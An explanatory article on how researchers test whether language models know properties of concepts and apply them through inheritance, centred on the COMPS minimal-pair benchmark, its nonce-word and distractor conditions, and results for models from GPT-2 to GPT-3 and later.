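# Testing whether language models understand concepts and their properties: separating knowledge from robust reasoning

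## Concepts, properties and how language models are tested on them

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and in the process it picks up many facts about the world, such as that robins fly, that horses have hooves and that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers have spent several years building tests of how well models can use such facts. A model may correctly answer that robins fly because its training text contained many sentences about flying robins. It may then fail when asked about an unfamiliar creature described as a robin, although the answer takes only the same fact and one short step of reasoning. A single test score often doesn't distinguish between having a fact and being able to use it reliably.

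Most of the vocabulary comes from the psychology of human memory. A concept is a category that a mind or a model represents, such as robin, chair or haiku. A property is something true of the members of a concept, such as "can fly". The is-a relation links a concept to a broader one, as in "a robin is a bird" and "a bird is an animal". Property inheritance is the inference that a member of a category has the properties of that category. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022), a set of test sentences described in the next section, gives the example of someone who knows only that Luna is a cat and infers that Luna can meow and has a tail.

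### Where the idea of inheritance came from

In *Semantic Memory*, the computer scientist Ross Quillian (1966) proposed storing information as a network of linked meanings, with the aim of answering questions nobody had anticipated when storing it. He contrasted this with an earlier project, Synthex, which stored text word for word with an index of every word. Synthex could find statements that might be relevant to a question, but it generally could not answer by inference.

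With the psychologist Allan Collins, Quillian turned the idea into a theory of human memory in 1969. Baylor University's *Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a laboratory text for students, explains how it works. Each concept is a node. "Isa" links run upward from robin to bird and from bird to animal, and other links attach properties to nodes. The network stores each property once, at the most general level where it applies, so "can fly" is attached to bird rather than separately to robin, eagle and sparrow. Exceptions are stored with the concept they apply to, so the ostrich node records that ostriches do not fly. To check whether a robin can eat, a person climbs from robin to bird to animal, where the property is stored. Climbing should take time, and Collins and Quillian found that people took about 75 milliseconds longer to confirm a sentence for each extra level.

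Later experiments often failed to find this pattern, and a rival account held that people simply compare the features of two concepts. Edward Smith reviewed the dispute in 1978 and thought both processes might be at work. Researchers could not control what people already knew. A person may have memorised that whales are mammals, for example, and have no need to infer it. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, avoided this problem by teaching people invented categories. In three of their four experiments the response times did not fit the network theory, and in two of those people were faster when the chain was longer. In the fourth, which gave the predicted result, people memorised only pairs of nonsense names (all PIMs are BOTs, all BOTs are RELs) and had to chain them together during the test. Confirming a true sentence took 3.3 seconds on average for one link, 5.3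 for two and 6.9 for three, and accuracy fell from 87% on the memorised pairs to under 70% on the inferred ones. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people can infer through a hierarchy but avoid doing so whenever a quicker method is available.

A test that requires flawless inference holds models to a standard that people do not meet, at least with unfamiliar material. A correct answer about a familiar concept is also weak evidence of inference, because the answer may already have been in memory. Murphy and colleagues illustrate this with the muffelet, an imaginary breed of dog. Nobody has stored facts about muffelets, but anyone told that a muffelet is a dog can infer that it has four legs and probably barks. Tests of language models use nonce words (invented words such as "wug") for the same reason.

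Inheritance also has exceptions, and the standard example is the penguin, a bird that can't fly. *Concepts* (Shea, 2024) describes Eleanor Rosch's proposal that people sort things by prototypes, which are sets of properties that members of a category typically have. A penguin has enough of these properties to count as a bird, but it is atypical, and people classify atypical members more slowly and less accurately. Language models show a weaker version of this pattern. Misra's doctoral dissertation, *On Semantic Cognition, Inductive Generalization, and Language Models*, tested 19 models and found positive but modest correlations with human ratings of typicality. Penguins are useful in tests because they resemble robins in many other ways. To recognize that robins fly and penguins don't, a model needs something more specific than the general association between birds and flying.

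### Knowing, applying, and applying robustly

If a model gives a high probability to "fly" after "Robins can", that is evidence of knowledge. If the text first states that a wug is a robin, and the model then makes "can fly" likely for the wug, that is application, the use of a known fact to settle a particular case. Application is robust if the model still answers correctly after changes that should not matter, such as calling the wug "a type of robin" or mentioning that some penguins live nearby. The penguins are a distractor, which is irrelevant but plausible material that a tester adds to see whether the model still gives the right answer.

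Whether a model knows a fact, such as that robins fly, depends on how it is asked. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that a model that learns a fact for one question format often does not learn it for another, even when it is already competent at the other format. Facts learned through tasks where the model generates an answer generally transfer to other tasks, but the reverse does not hold.

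*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) also distinguishes memorisation from a looser ability that it calls comprehension. Memorisation is near-exact reproduction of text the system has seen before, and it tolerates only small changes of wording. A well-known symptom of something like memorisation is the reversal curse, in which a model can name a celebrity's mother but cannot name the celebrity when given the mother's name. Comprehension in this sense survives rewording, but it may still rely on which words tend to occur together, so giving the same answer to differently worded questions is not enough to show that a model reasoned.

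The line between retrieval and reasoning is partly a matter of convention. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines retrieval as recalling a fact with little or no transformation, and reasoning as combining or transforming information through inference, calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing situation. Most tasks need some of each, so the paper places them on a continuum. A science question may require a particular fact and then several steps of inference from it, and the total score on a set of such questions does not show which part a model can do. The mixture also varies by subject. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compared mathematics with medicine and found that in four of five medical benchmarks, accuracy correlated more strongly with the quality of a model's knowledge than with the quality of its reasoning.

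Property inheritance is near the retrieval end of this continuum because it takes only one or two facts and a single step. It is therefore a modest test of reasoning, but a failure is easy to interpret because few things could have gone wrong.

### How a minimal pair works

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The most familiar kind of model works from left to right, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To get the probability of a phrase, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in light of everything before it. The products quickly become tiny, so researchers use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

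log p("can fly" given "A robin") = log p("can" given "A robin") + log p("fly" given "A robin can")

A log-probability is zero if the text is certain and negative otherwise. The closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. The numbers below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Context | p("can") | p("fly") after "can" | p("can fly") | log p("can fly") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robin | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 | −4.61 |
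| A penguin | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.002 | −6.21 |

The two sentences form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one controlled respect, here the name of the bird. The imaginary model passes the item because "can fly" scores about 1.6 higher after "A robin", which makes the phrase five times as probable there. Misra and colleagues report real scores for GPT-J, a 2021 model that is small by present standards. The phrase "has hooves" scored −3.829 after "A horse" and −4.963 after "A dog", so GPT-J also passed.

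In both cases the property phrase stays the same and only the context changes. Taking the bird as given keeps the frequency of its name from affecting the result, as it would if one compared the probabilities of whole sentences. Suppose the model gives "A penguin" a probability of 0.001 as an opening and "A robin" only 0.0001, because its training text contained more sentences that begin with penguins. The robin sentence then has a total probability of 0.0001 × 0.010, or one in a million, and the penguin sentence has 0.001 × 0.002, or two in a million. The false sentence is twice as probable, even though the model still connects flying more strongly with robins than with penguins.

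Testing different property phrases on the same bird would cause another problem. A model would assign a lower probability to a true but wordy property, such as "can regurgitate food for its young", than to "can fly" or many false properties, only because the phrase is longer and less common.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) formally explains why such controls matter in tests of grammar. In its analysis, a sentence's probability depends both on how likely anyone is to want to express its message and on whether it expresses that message grammatically. The first factor can outweigh the second. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people write mostly about one moon. A fair grammar test therefore compares sentences with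 nearly the same message. Tests of concepts differ slightly because they measure the effect of a difference in message, such as between a robin that flies and a penguin that flies, but they still have to keep everything else constant.

Some critics object to testing grammar by comparing sentence probabilities. They argue that if a model had command of grammar, there should be a cut-off probability with grammatical sentences above it and ungrammatical ones below, making comparison unnecessary. Hu and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect such a cut-off, because a correct sentence about an unusual subject can easily be less probable than a garbled sentence about a common one. They tested predictions from their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, and the results supported them.

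The reply also applies to properties, perhaps more strongly. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, point out that people seldom write down what is obvious, such as that wheels are round. A true property can therefore have a low absolute probability. Comparing two contexts is partly robust to this, but a pass shows only that the model connects the property more strongly with one concept than with the other, not that it treats the sentence as true.

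### Chance level and shortcuts

A minimal pair is a forced choice in which one of the two versions must score higher, so random guessing is right half the time and the chance level is 50%. Stricter scoring rules lower this level. If credit requires getting four separate pairs right, random guessing succeeds only 6.25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If a model scores well below chance over many items, random guessing does not explain the result, and something in the model must be consistently favoring the wrong answer.

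A score above chance rules out guessing but doesn't show how the model reached its answers. It may have used a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. If all the wrong sentences in a test were about tables and teapots, a model could score very well by matching animal words with verbs for what animals do, without knowing anything specific about robins. Ivanova and colleagues note that "The fox chased the rabbit" is a more common sentence than its reverse, so a model could pick the plausible one from memory. They also describe an older family of tests, in which a system judges whether one sentence follows from another. Models could often get the answer from word statistics or from habits of phrasing among the people who wrote the items.

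A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Wang and colleagues, for example, use logistic regression to predict the correct option of a multiple-choice question from the activations before the model answers. A successful probe would not prove that the model itself uses the information.

### Earlier tests

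The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2012, already used pairs. In its best-known item, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. The other version replaces "big" with "small", so that "it" refers to the suitcase instead of the trophy. Grammar alone doesn't determine the referent, so the reader has to know something about containers. According to Ivanova and colleagues, later versions of the challenge relaxed the requirement that items come in pairs.

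LAMA, which Fabio Petroni and colleagues published in 2019, was a large fill-in-the-blank test of facts. The model received a statement such as "Dante was born in ____", and the researchers checked whether it ranked the right word first. This works well for birthplaces, but Misra and colleagues explain why it works badly for the properties of everyday concepts. The blank holds a single word or token, which excludes a property like "has striped patterns". And "Ravens can ____" has many right answers, so a model that puts "croak" first would be marked wrong if the expected answer is "fly".

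In 2020 Alex Warstadt and colleagues released BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs that test points of English grammar. A typical pair contains a sentence whose verb agrees with its subject and the same sentence with the verb in the wrong form. The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

Misra and colleagues used this method to test the same knowledge as the fill-in-the-blank tests. The property can now be a phrase of any length, and each item has a definite wrong answer to compare against, so the model no longer has to produce the one expected answer when many would be right. However, testing one property properly takes several pairs, and the difficulty of each pair depends on the wrong answer the designer chose. For example, a model that distinguishes a robin from a table may not distinguish it from a penguin.

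## COMPS: robins, penguins and wugs

COMPS (Conceptual Minimal Pair Sentences) is a test set that Misra and colleagues released in 2022 and published at a computational linguistics conference the following year. It has three levels. On the easiest, BASE, a model passes an item if it connects a property such as flying more strongly with a robin than with a penguin. Items on the next level, WUGS, include the statement that a wug is a robin, and the model has to connect flying with the wug. The hardest level, WUGS-DIST, adds a second invented creature as a distractor. The wug items reuse facts from BASE, so a researcher can check whether a model that failed on the wug had the fact about robins.

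### The facts behind the sentences

Marking answers right or wrong requires a list of which properties are true of which concepts. Psychologists compile such lists, known as property norms, by asking people to write down what they know about a thing. COMPS uses norms from a research centre in Cambridge, described in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013). The researchers recruited 123 speakers of British English and showed each concept to 30 of them. Participants saw a word such as "zebra", picked a linking word such as "is", "has" or "does" from a menu, and completed the phrase, giving at least five properties per concept. The researchers merged answers that meant the same thing, such as living in the sea and living in the ocean, and kept every property that two or more people had given. The first release covers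 638 concepts.

People doing this task mostly mention distinctive properties. For "turtle", 23 of the 30 participants wrote that it has a shell, four mentioned a tail, and three wrote that it eats. Only two mentioned its head, and both did so because they thought it was small.

Norms also contain only true properties. To get false ones, researchers who tested language models on the CSLB data had assumed that a property was false of every concept nobody had listed it for. *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) found that this assumption fails badly. Participants had listed "has a mouth" for only 6 of the 152 animals, so a test could treat the other 146 as having no mouth. The COMPS paper gives the same count for "can breathe". The test would have marked a model wrong for correctly attributing breathing to any of the remaining animals.

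Misra, Rayz and Ettinger filled in the missing properties by hand. COMPS uses the resulting dataset, XCSLB, which has 521 concepts and 3,645 properties. As well as absurd omissions like breathing, they corrected less obvious ones. The original data listed "has teeth", for example, for only 45 of the 67 concepts it might fit, and left it out for the kangaroo and the buffalo. Misra and colleagues suspect that such gaps led earlier studies to underestimate what models knew. More recently, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *AI-Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts*, added answers from language models to a set of human norms and checked the quality against human judgments. This is quicker than filling gaps by hand, but the resulting norms would be an awkward answer key for a test like COMPS, because some of the answers came from language models.

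### Choosing the wrong animal

For each property, Misra and colleagues took up to ten concepts that have it. They then paired each of these with four concepts that lack it. Three of the four are as similar as possible to the right concept, each by a different measure, and the fourth is random. For the zebra and the property "has striped patterns", the procedure gave these four:

| Basis for the choice | Wrong concept | Similarity to zebra |
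|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | horse | 0.88 |
| Shared properties | deer | 0.63 |
| Word co-occurrence | giraffe | 0.75 |
| Random | bat | none computed |

The taxonomic measure uses WordNet, a large database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories. Two concepts score high if the narrowest category that contains both is deep in the hierarchy, as it is for zebras and horses. The measure of shared properties uses XCSLB. It divides the number of properties that both animals have by the number that at least one of them has, so a score of 0.63 for zebras and deer means that they share 63% of their combined properties. The co-occurrence measure compares numerical summaries of the words that appear near each animal's name in ordinary text. Zebras and giraffes appear in writing about the same places, regardless of how they are related biologically. The three measures use different scales,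 so the table does not show that a horse is more like a zebra than a giraffe is.

Using similar concepts as wrong answers makes the test harder but also more sensitive to errors in the norms. The procedure picks the most similar concept that isn't recorded as having the property. If XCSLB failed to record that horses have mouths, the horse would be the first choice for an animal without a mouth, because it is the closest concept to the zebra. A random choice would often be something like a teapot, which would avoid the problem. The hand corrections were therefore more important for COMPS than they would have been for a test with random wrong answers.

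The procedure produced 49,280 pairs. As each true fact comes with four wrong concepts, this amounts to 12,320 facts.

### From robins to wugs

A BASE item compares "A robin can fly" with "A penguin can fly." Because robins and penguins are both birds, a model can't pass just by associating flying with birds or animals in general.

A model might still pass because its training text contained "a robin can fly" or something close to it. WUGS removes this shortcut with items such as "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly", each paired with a version that replaces "robin" with "penguin". Training text is unlikely to contain these sentences, which link the bird to the property through an invented word. Misra and colleagues restricted this level to the 152 animals, which left 944 properties and 13,888 pairs, and kept the same wrong animals as in BASE. They used four nonce words (wug, dax, blicket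 and fep) equally often so that the quirks of one word could not determine the result.

A model could also pass WUGS by another shortcut. One sentence in each pair contains "robin" and the other contains "penguin", so a model that makes "fly" more probable whenever "robin" occurs nearby would pass without using the information that the wug is a robin. It would raise the probability of "fly" just as much after "A wug ate a robin".

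In WUGS-DIST, both versions introduce a wug that is a robin and a dax that is a penguin. One then ends with "Therefore, a wug can fly" and the other with "Therefore, a dax can fly". Everything before the final sentence is identical, so the presence of "robin" alone can't favor either version, and the model has to keep track of which creature is which. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), a later test of what models infer about invented things from connecting words, uses two nonce words for the same reason. With only one, a model could rely on which words tend to occur together, and it would have no other candidate to choose.

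The distractor can come in two places. In the "before" condition, the penguin comes first and the robin second. In the "in-between" condition, the robin comes first, and the sentence about the penguin separates it from the conclusion. Both conditions have the same facts and the same right answer.

Misra and colleagues report the log-probabilities GPT-J assigns to "has hooves" in one matched set of items, where the right animal is a horse and the wrong one is a dog. GPT-J passes an item when the phrase is more probable for the horse than for the dog.

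| Level | Horse version | Dog version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | −3.829 | −4.963 | 1.134 |
| WUGS | −2.153 | −3.392 | 1.239 |
| WUGS-DIST, before | −2.919 | −2.895 | −0.024 |
| WUGS-DIST, in-between | −3.616 | −3.092 | −0.524 |

GPT-J associates hooves with horses, and also with an invented creature, a fep, if the prompt describes it as a horse. This preference disappears when the prompt also describes a second invented creature as a dog. In the before condition, "has hooves" gets almost the same score for both creatures. In the in-between condition, it is about 1.7 times as probable for the dog as for the horse.

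### What 22 models scored

Misra and colleagues tested 22 models with between 11 million and 6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Nine of them, the GPT-2 family from OpenAI and GPT-Neo and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI, predict text from left to right. The other thirteen, from the BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA families, are masked language models, which predict a missing word from the text on both sides of it. A masked model doesn't directly give the probability of a phrase, so the researchers used a common substitute. They hid the tokens of the property phrase one at a time and added up the log-probabilities the model gave them.

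These are models of 2018 to 2021, and the results are best read as history. The chance level is 50% in every row.

| Set | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| BASE, all concepts | 68.4% |
| BASE, animals only | 67.1% |
| WUGS | 68.9% |
| WUGS-DIST, before | 59.2% |
| WUGS-DIST, in-between | 47.2% |

The BASE average combines two different results. Models did well when the wrong concept was random, for example when they had to attribute breathing to a bear rather than a bottle, and even the weakest model got 71% of those pairs right. With similar concepts, such as a walrus and a shark for the property "is a mammal", accuracy fell by as much as 25 points. The best score on any set of similar concepts was GPT-J's 76%, only a little above the weakest model's score on the random ones. It made little difference whether the similarity came from taxonomy, shared properties or co-occurrence.

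A stricter score gives credit for a fact only if the model ranks the right concept above all four wrong ones, which lowers the chance level to 6.25%. GPT-J, again the best model, scored 53%. This is far above chance, but for almost half of the facts, the model gave the property a higher probability with at least one wrong concept than with the right one.

The 53% is also higher than one would expect if GPT-J's errors were spread evenly across facts. GPT-J scored at most 76% on each of the three sets of similar concepts. If its successes on these were independent, it would get all three right at most 44% of the time (0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76), and adding the random concept could only lower this. So the errors must cluster. For some facts GPT-J chooses the right concept over every alternative, and for others it fails repeatedly, which the average over single pairs doesn't show.

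Results also varied by type of property. The best strict score was 71% for taxonomic properties such as "is a mammal", 57% for functions such as "is used to hit nails", and 50% for visual properties such as "has webbed feet". It was lowest, at 43%, for properties that involve the other senses, such as "makes grunting sounds". A common explanation for weaker results on perceptual properties is that people seldom write down what anyone can perceive. Misra and colleagues note, however, that the gap between perceptual and other properties was smaller than in most earlier work, perhaps because XCSLB has fewer missing entries.

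In WUGS, models did slightly better when an invented creature was introduced as a known animal (68.9%) than when they were tested on the same animals directly (67.1%), so they were evidently not relying on memorised phrases like "a robin can fly". But accuracy dropped by 9.7 points when the distractor came first and by 21.7 points when it came in between, which left the in-between average statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

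### The most recently named creature

The difference between the two distractor conditions is more informative than either score alone. A program with no knowledge of birds could always assign the property to the nonce word introduced last. In the before condition, the dax (a penguin) always comes first and the wug (a robin) second, so the program would correctly pick the wug every time and score 100%. In the in-between condition, the dax comes second, so the program would pick the dax every time and score 0%.

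| Strategy | Before | In-between | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct inference | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Last-named creature | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| First-named creature | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The program follows a rigid rule, but its average score alone would suggest that it was guessing, and its score in the before condition alone would suggest that it had mastered property inheritance. Comparing the scores from both conditions makes the rule obvious, because the order of the sentences determines whether this program answers correctly, when it should make no difference to a reasoner.

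Real models are less tidy, but a little algebra helps in reading their scores. Suppose that a model infers correctly on a share *k* of the items, follows the last-named rule on a share *r*, and guesses on the rest. Its two accuracies are then:

before = (1 + *k* + *r*) / 2

in-between = (1 + *k* − *r*) / 2

The averages are 59.2% and 47.2%. Their difference gives *r* = 12%, and their sum minus 100% gives *k* = 6.4%. On this simple account, the typical model of the time inferred correctly on about one item in sixteen and guessed on most of the others.

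However, the average over 22 models hides a large difference between the two kinds of model. The distractor hurt both kinds, but its position had no systematic effect on the masked models. Position strongly affected the left-to-right models, and the effect grew with model size in both of their families. GPT-J, the largest, scored 26.2 points below chance in the in-between condition, an accuracy of about 24% on items whose BASE version it had passed. Guessing can't explain such a score over thousands of items. By the equations above, *r* has to exceed *k* by 52 percentage points, so the model was answering more than half of the items by something equivalent to the last-named rule.

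The rule describes a tendency that doesn't hold for every item. In the hooves example, GPT-J narrowly failed in the before condition too, even though the horse was the last animal mentioned and following the rule would have given the right answer.

Larger models had the same problem. Misra and colleagues also tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with up to 175 billion parameters, on a sample of 1,200 pairs from each set, because running every pair through a paid service would have been too expensive. Every version scored below chance in the in-between condition. The largest scored about 91% on WUGS without a distractor, so neither the facts nor the format explains the failure. Three further versions had additional training on human demonstrations, and two of these were also trained on computer code. Training on code might have helped, because programmers have to keep track of which variable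 holds which value, but it brought no clear improvement. One of the versions trained on code, text-davinci-002, scored below chance even in the before condition.

The choice of nonce words could have produced these results. "Wug" comes from a 1958 experiment on how children learn grammar, and it appears on Wikipedia, usually as the name of a birdlike creature. A model might therefore be less likely to choose a sentence in which a wug has hooves. Misra and colleagues repeated the test with random strings such as "kifosa" and "lepuvu", and models made the same choice as before on 80% of items. They also tried the wording "a wug is a type of robin", which left 90% of choices unchanged. The broad pattern held in both cases. With the new names, however, agreement was 93% on WUGS but only about 73% on the two distractor sets, where random choices would have agreed half the time. Changing a meaningless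 name therefore changed a model's answer on more than a quarter of the distractor items, which is further evidence that the distractor left models without a firm basis for choosing.

### Right answers without the fact

The slight improvement from BASE to WUGS should have been a warning, because WUGS adds a step to the same task. To infer that a wug can fly because it is a robin, a model needs the fact that robins can fly, so WUGS should be at least as hard as BASE. If scores go up, the model must be getting some of the right answers without using that fact.

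Misra and colleagues looked at the items whose BASE version a model had failed, for example by giving "can fly" a higher probability after "A penguin" than after "A robin". A model that consistently applied what it had learned would also attribute flying to the wug that is a penguin, and would get nearly all of these items wrong. But models got 41.3% of them right on WUGS. With distractors, they got 55.6% right in the before condition and 42.8% in the in-between condition. Misra and colleagues call these successes spurious.

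Models failed about 33% of the animal items on BASE, then got 41.3% of those right on WUGS, or roughly 14% of all items. They got 69% of all WUGS items right, so about one in five correct inferences depended on a fact the model had failed to show it knew on BASE.

The two distractor results also fit the rule of choosing the creature named last. Without the relevant fact, models scored above chance when that creature was the right answer and below chance when it wasn't.

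A model may fail on BASE even if it has learned the fact. The two scores may be so close that any change of wording reverses them. People also rarely write bare sentences like "A horse has hooves", so a model may assign them a low probability without more context. In the GPT-J example, "has hooves" was about five times as probable in the WUGS version as in the BASE version, presumably because "therefore" leads a reader to expect a statement of fact. In some spurious successes, then, the WUGS sentence may have brought out knowledge that the BASE sentence did not. Misra and colleagues think the models more likely relied on superficial cues, and the effect of distractors supports this view.

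Scoring the inheritance sets only on items that the model passed on BASE fixes this. It removes credit for conclusions when the model hasn't shown that it knows the premise. It is also fairer, because a model that never learned that walruses are mammals should not lose marks for inference when it fails to extend the property to a wug. By the same rough arithmetic, average accuracy on the remaining items would be about 82% on WUGS, 61% in the before condition and 49% in the in-between condition, which widens the gap between having no distractor and having one. Misra and colleagues report that their conclusions stayed the same after this filtering, and the GPT-J result above already includes it.

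A model can easily pass the filter by luck, because it only has to choose between two sentences. Suppose, crudely, that models know some facts for certain and guess on the rest. To score 67% on BASE, they need to know only 34%, since half of their guesses on the other 66% will be right. About half of the items that pass the filter would then be lucky guesses. Real knowledge comes in degrees, so this probably overstates the problem, but a stricter filter would be safer. With its existing items, COMPS could require a model to prefer the right concept to all four wrong ones before counting its inferences about the right one. Neither filter controls for word association on WUGS or for the last-named rule. Even with the knowledge that robins fly, a model can still pick the dax because it was named last.

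### Limits, and what has happened since

Misra and colleagues gave the models each item without instructions or examples. Andrew Lampinen, who studies both human and machine cognition, had objected to this practice in 2022. Psychologists explain a task to their human participants and often let them practise, while a language model gets only a sentence, which it has to continue as any of the many people who wrote its training text might have. Misra and colleagues accept the criticism, but they point out that examples could also give a model new shortcuts to copy.

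COMPS also did not test people on the distractors, and describes whether people would always keep the wug and the dax apart as an open question. The paper's defence is that it tests whether models consistently use the facts they have, which is reasonable to expect however people perform, and doesn't compare models with humans. This is fair, but it means the scores are no evidence that models reason worse than people.

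The test is also purely behavioral. It records which sentence a model assigns a higher probability. The last rule mentioned describes those choices, but we can't tell from the scores what inside GPT-J produced them. Finally, the sentences are all in English, although a multilingual version of the test now exists.

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 have no published scores on COMPS. The figures in this section describe models up to GPT-3 and its immediate successors, and may not hold for current systems. The closest to an update is *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024). It reports that newer open models such as Llama-3-8B still averaged near chance on the distractor set without examples, and that adding worked examples to the prompt changed the results considerably.

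Researchers who train very small models also use COMPS. The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train a language model on no more text than a child might encounter, at most 10 million or 100 million words depending on the track. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists COMPS among the tests in the competition's official evaluation for 2026. These scores have little bearing on what large models can do, but they are useful because the researchers control the training and can see which changes improve which level of the test.

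Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained models with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on fixed amounts of text. As the models grew, scores on the grammar test BLiMP soon stopped improving, but COMPS scores kept rising over much of the range, especially with 50 million words of text or more. They suggest that COMPS depends more on memorised associations between concepts and properties, which larger models have more room to store. If so, a higher overall COMPS score may reflect more memorised associations and no improvement in inference.

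An experiment on visual knowledge separates knowledge from robust reasoning more directly. Before training begins, a language model normally represents each word by random numbers. In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) replaced some of these with numbers computed from pictures of the things the words name, then trained the model on about 10 million words of text. She tried this in nine configurations, with different vocabularies and image-processing systems, and compared each model with one that started from random numbers. The pictures raised accuracy by an average of 1.37 points on BASE and 3.65 points on WUGS, and both gains appeared in all nine configurations. In the distractor conditions, the average change was about zero.

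The larger gain on WUGS doesn't necessarily mean that the models got better at inference. A stronger association between a banana and yellow, or a zebra and stripes, is enough to pass either level. The two gains are also not strictly comparable, because in the original sets WUGS covers only animals while BASE covers everything from animals to tools. Bylinina thinks that the pictures improved the models' knowledge of properties, and that surface cues dominate once a distractor is present.

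## What the inheritance of properties in models depends on

COMPS showed that models often failed to assign a known property to the right creature, but not why they failed. The task may have been unclear to them. Or they may have relied on resemblance instead of categories. The two usually give the same answer because most birds resemble other birds. Later experiments examined both explanations, and one from October 2026 taught models a small set of invented categories to observe how the behavior developed during training.

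### Examples in the prompt

Lampinen's 2022 objection arose from a dispute about grammar. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models on sentences such as "The keys that the man beside the doors holds are rusty", where one clause sits inside another and each verb must agree with its own subject. However, as Millière and Rathkopf (2024) explain in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

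Millière and Rathkopf treat this as a case of the wider mistake of assuming that a failed test always reveals a missing ability. A student who knows the material can fail an exam from nerves, and a model can likewise fail a test because of demands unrelated to the ability being tested. Examples can remove such a demand from COMPS but can also introduce a shortcut.

In 2024 Misra and colleagues designed an experiment around this problem, using the hardest COMPS items, which have two invented creatures. They tested twelve open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, with up to six solved items in the prompt. No animal, property or invented word appeared in both the examples and the test. In some prompts the right creature was always named first, and in others it was always named second. A model could therefore match the examples either by giving the property to the right kind of animal, such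 as a flat tail to the creature that is a beaver, or by giving it to whichever creature was in the usual position. The test items came in both orders to show whether a model was relying on position.

The researchers also varied the form of the question. In the original form, they compared the probability of "has a flat tail" after each creature's name. In the new form, they asked the model which of the two creatures has a flat tail and compared the probabilities of the two names.

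In the original form, the eight models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions) began at chance and improved steadily as they saw more examples. They ended up about as accurate as they were on the familiar animals themselves, which is roughly the best a model can do when some of its facts about those animals are wrong, even if it inherits properties perfectly. With instructions but no examples, they stayed at chance, even when fairly elaborate instructions had them teach visiting aliens about the animals of Earth.

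Models did much worse on the new form. Misra and colleagues had expected models to copy positions more when the answer was a name, since a name corresponds directly to a position in the prompt and a property phrase does not. About 11 of 16 cases fitted this expectation, and in nine of them copying drastically reduced accuracy. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, two of the newer models, sometimes favoured the position in the examples but stayed well above chance.

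The models' copying was defensible, because the examples were ambiguous and a person who saw six answers in a row in the same position might notice the pattern too. But someone who understood the question would have no reason to attribute a beaver's tail to a gorilla when the order changed. Lampinen's objection holds for part of the COMPS result, because models could do much better when given examples. In many models, however, the improvement disappeared when the same inference was tested in another form.

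Four instruction-tuned models were above chance in both forms. One of them, OLMo-7B-Instruct, still favored the first-named creature even when the second was the right answer in every example in its prompt. GPT-J had favored the last-named creature on COMPS, so the preferred position differs between models.

### Category or similarity

In a 1998 study by Steven Sloman, people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds. In Collins and Quillian's network, robins and penguins should inherit the property equally. Sloman concluded that people might be judging similarity instead of consulting a stored hierarchy.

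Other evidence favors categories. *Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000) reviews 25 years of experiments on how people generalize properties. In one, Gelman and Markman found that children as young as four would extend an unfamiliar internal property between a blackbird and a flamingo in preference to a blackbird and a bat, although the blackbird looks more like the bat. Later work found that looks still had some influence beyond category membership. The earliest experiment, by Lance Rips in 1975, also showed an effect of similarity. People who heard that all the rabbits on an island had a new disease expected it to affect more of the dogs than of the bears.

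Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested which of the two governs inheritance in models. A typical question was "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" This reverses the COMPS design by using familiar animals and an invented property, so facts about flying or feathers can't supply the answer. The researchers collected 2,016 pairs of a category and one of its members, across 44 categories. They added 2,016 pairs of a category and a non-member. Half of the non-members were very similar to the category, and half were very dissimilar.

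They measured similarity in two ways, one based on text and the other on human judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out. The second gave these values for birds:

| Compared with "bird" | Similarity | A bird? |
|---|---|---|
| eagle | 0.95 | yes |
| bee | 0.92 | no |
| pelican | 0.90 | yes |
| gazelle | 0.87 | no |
| penguin | 0.82 | yes |
| cabinet | 0.08 | no |

No cut-off on this scale separates the birds from the rest. A model that relied only on this kind of similarity would extend the property to the bee before the pelican, and to the gazelle before the penguin.

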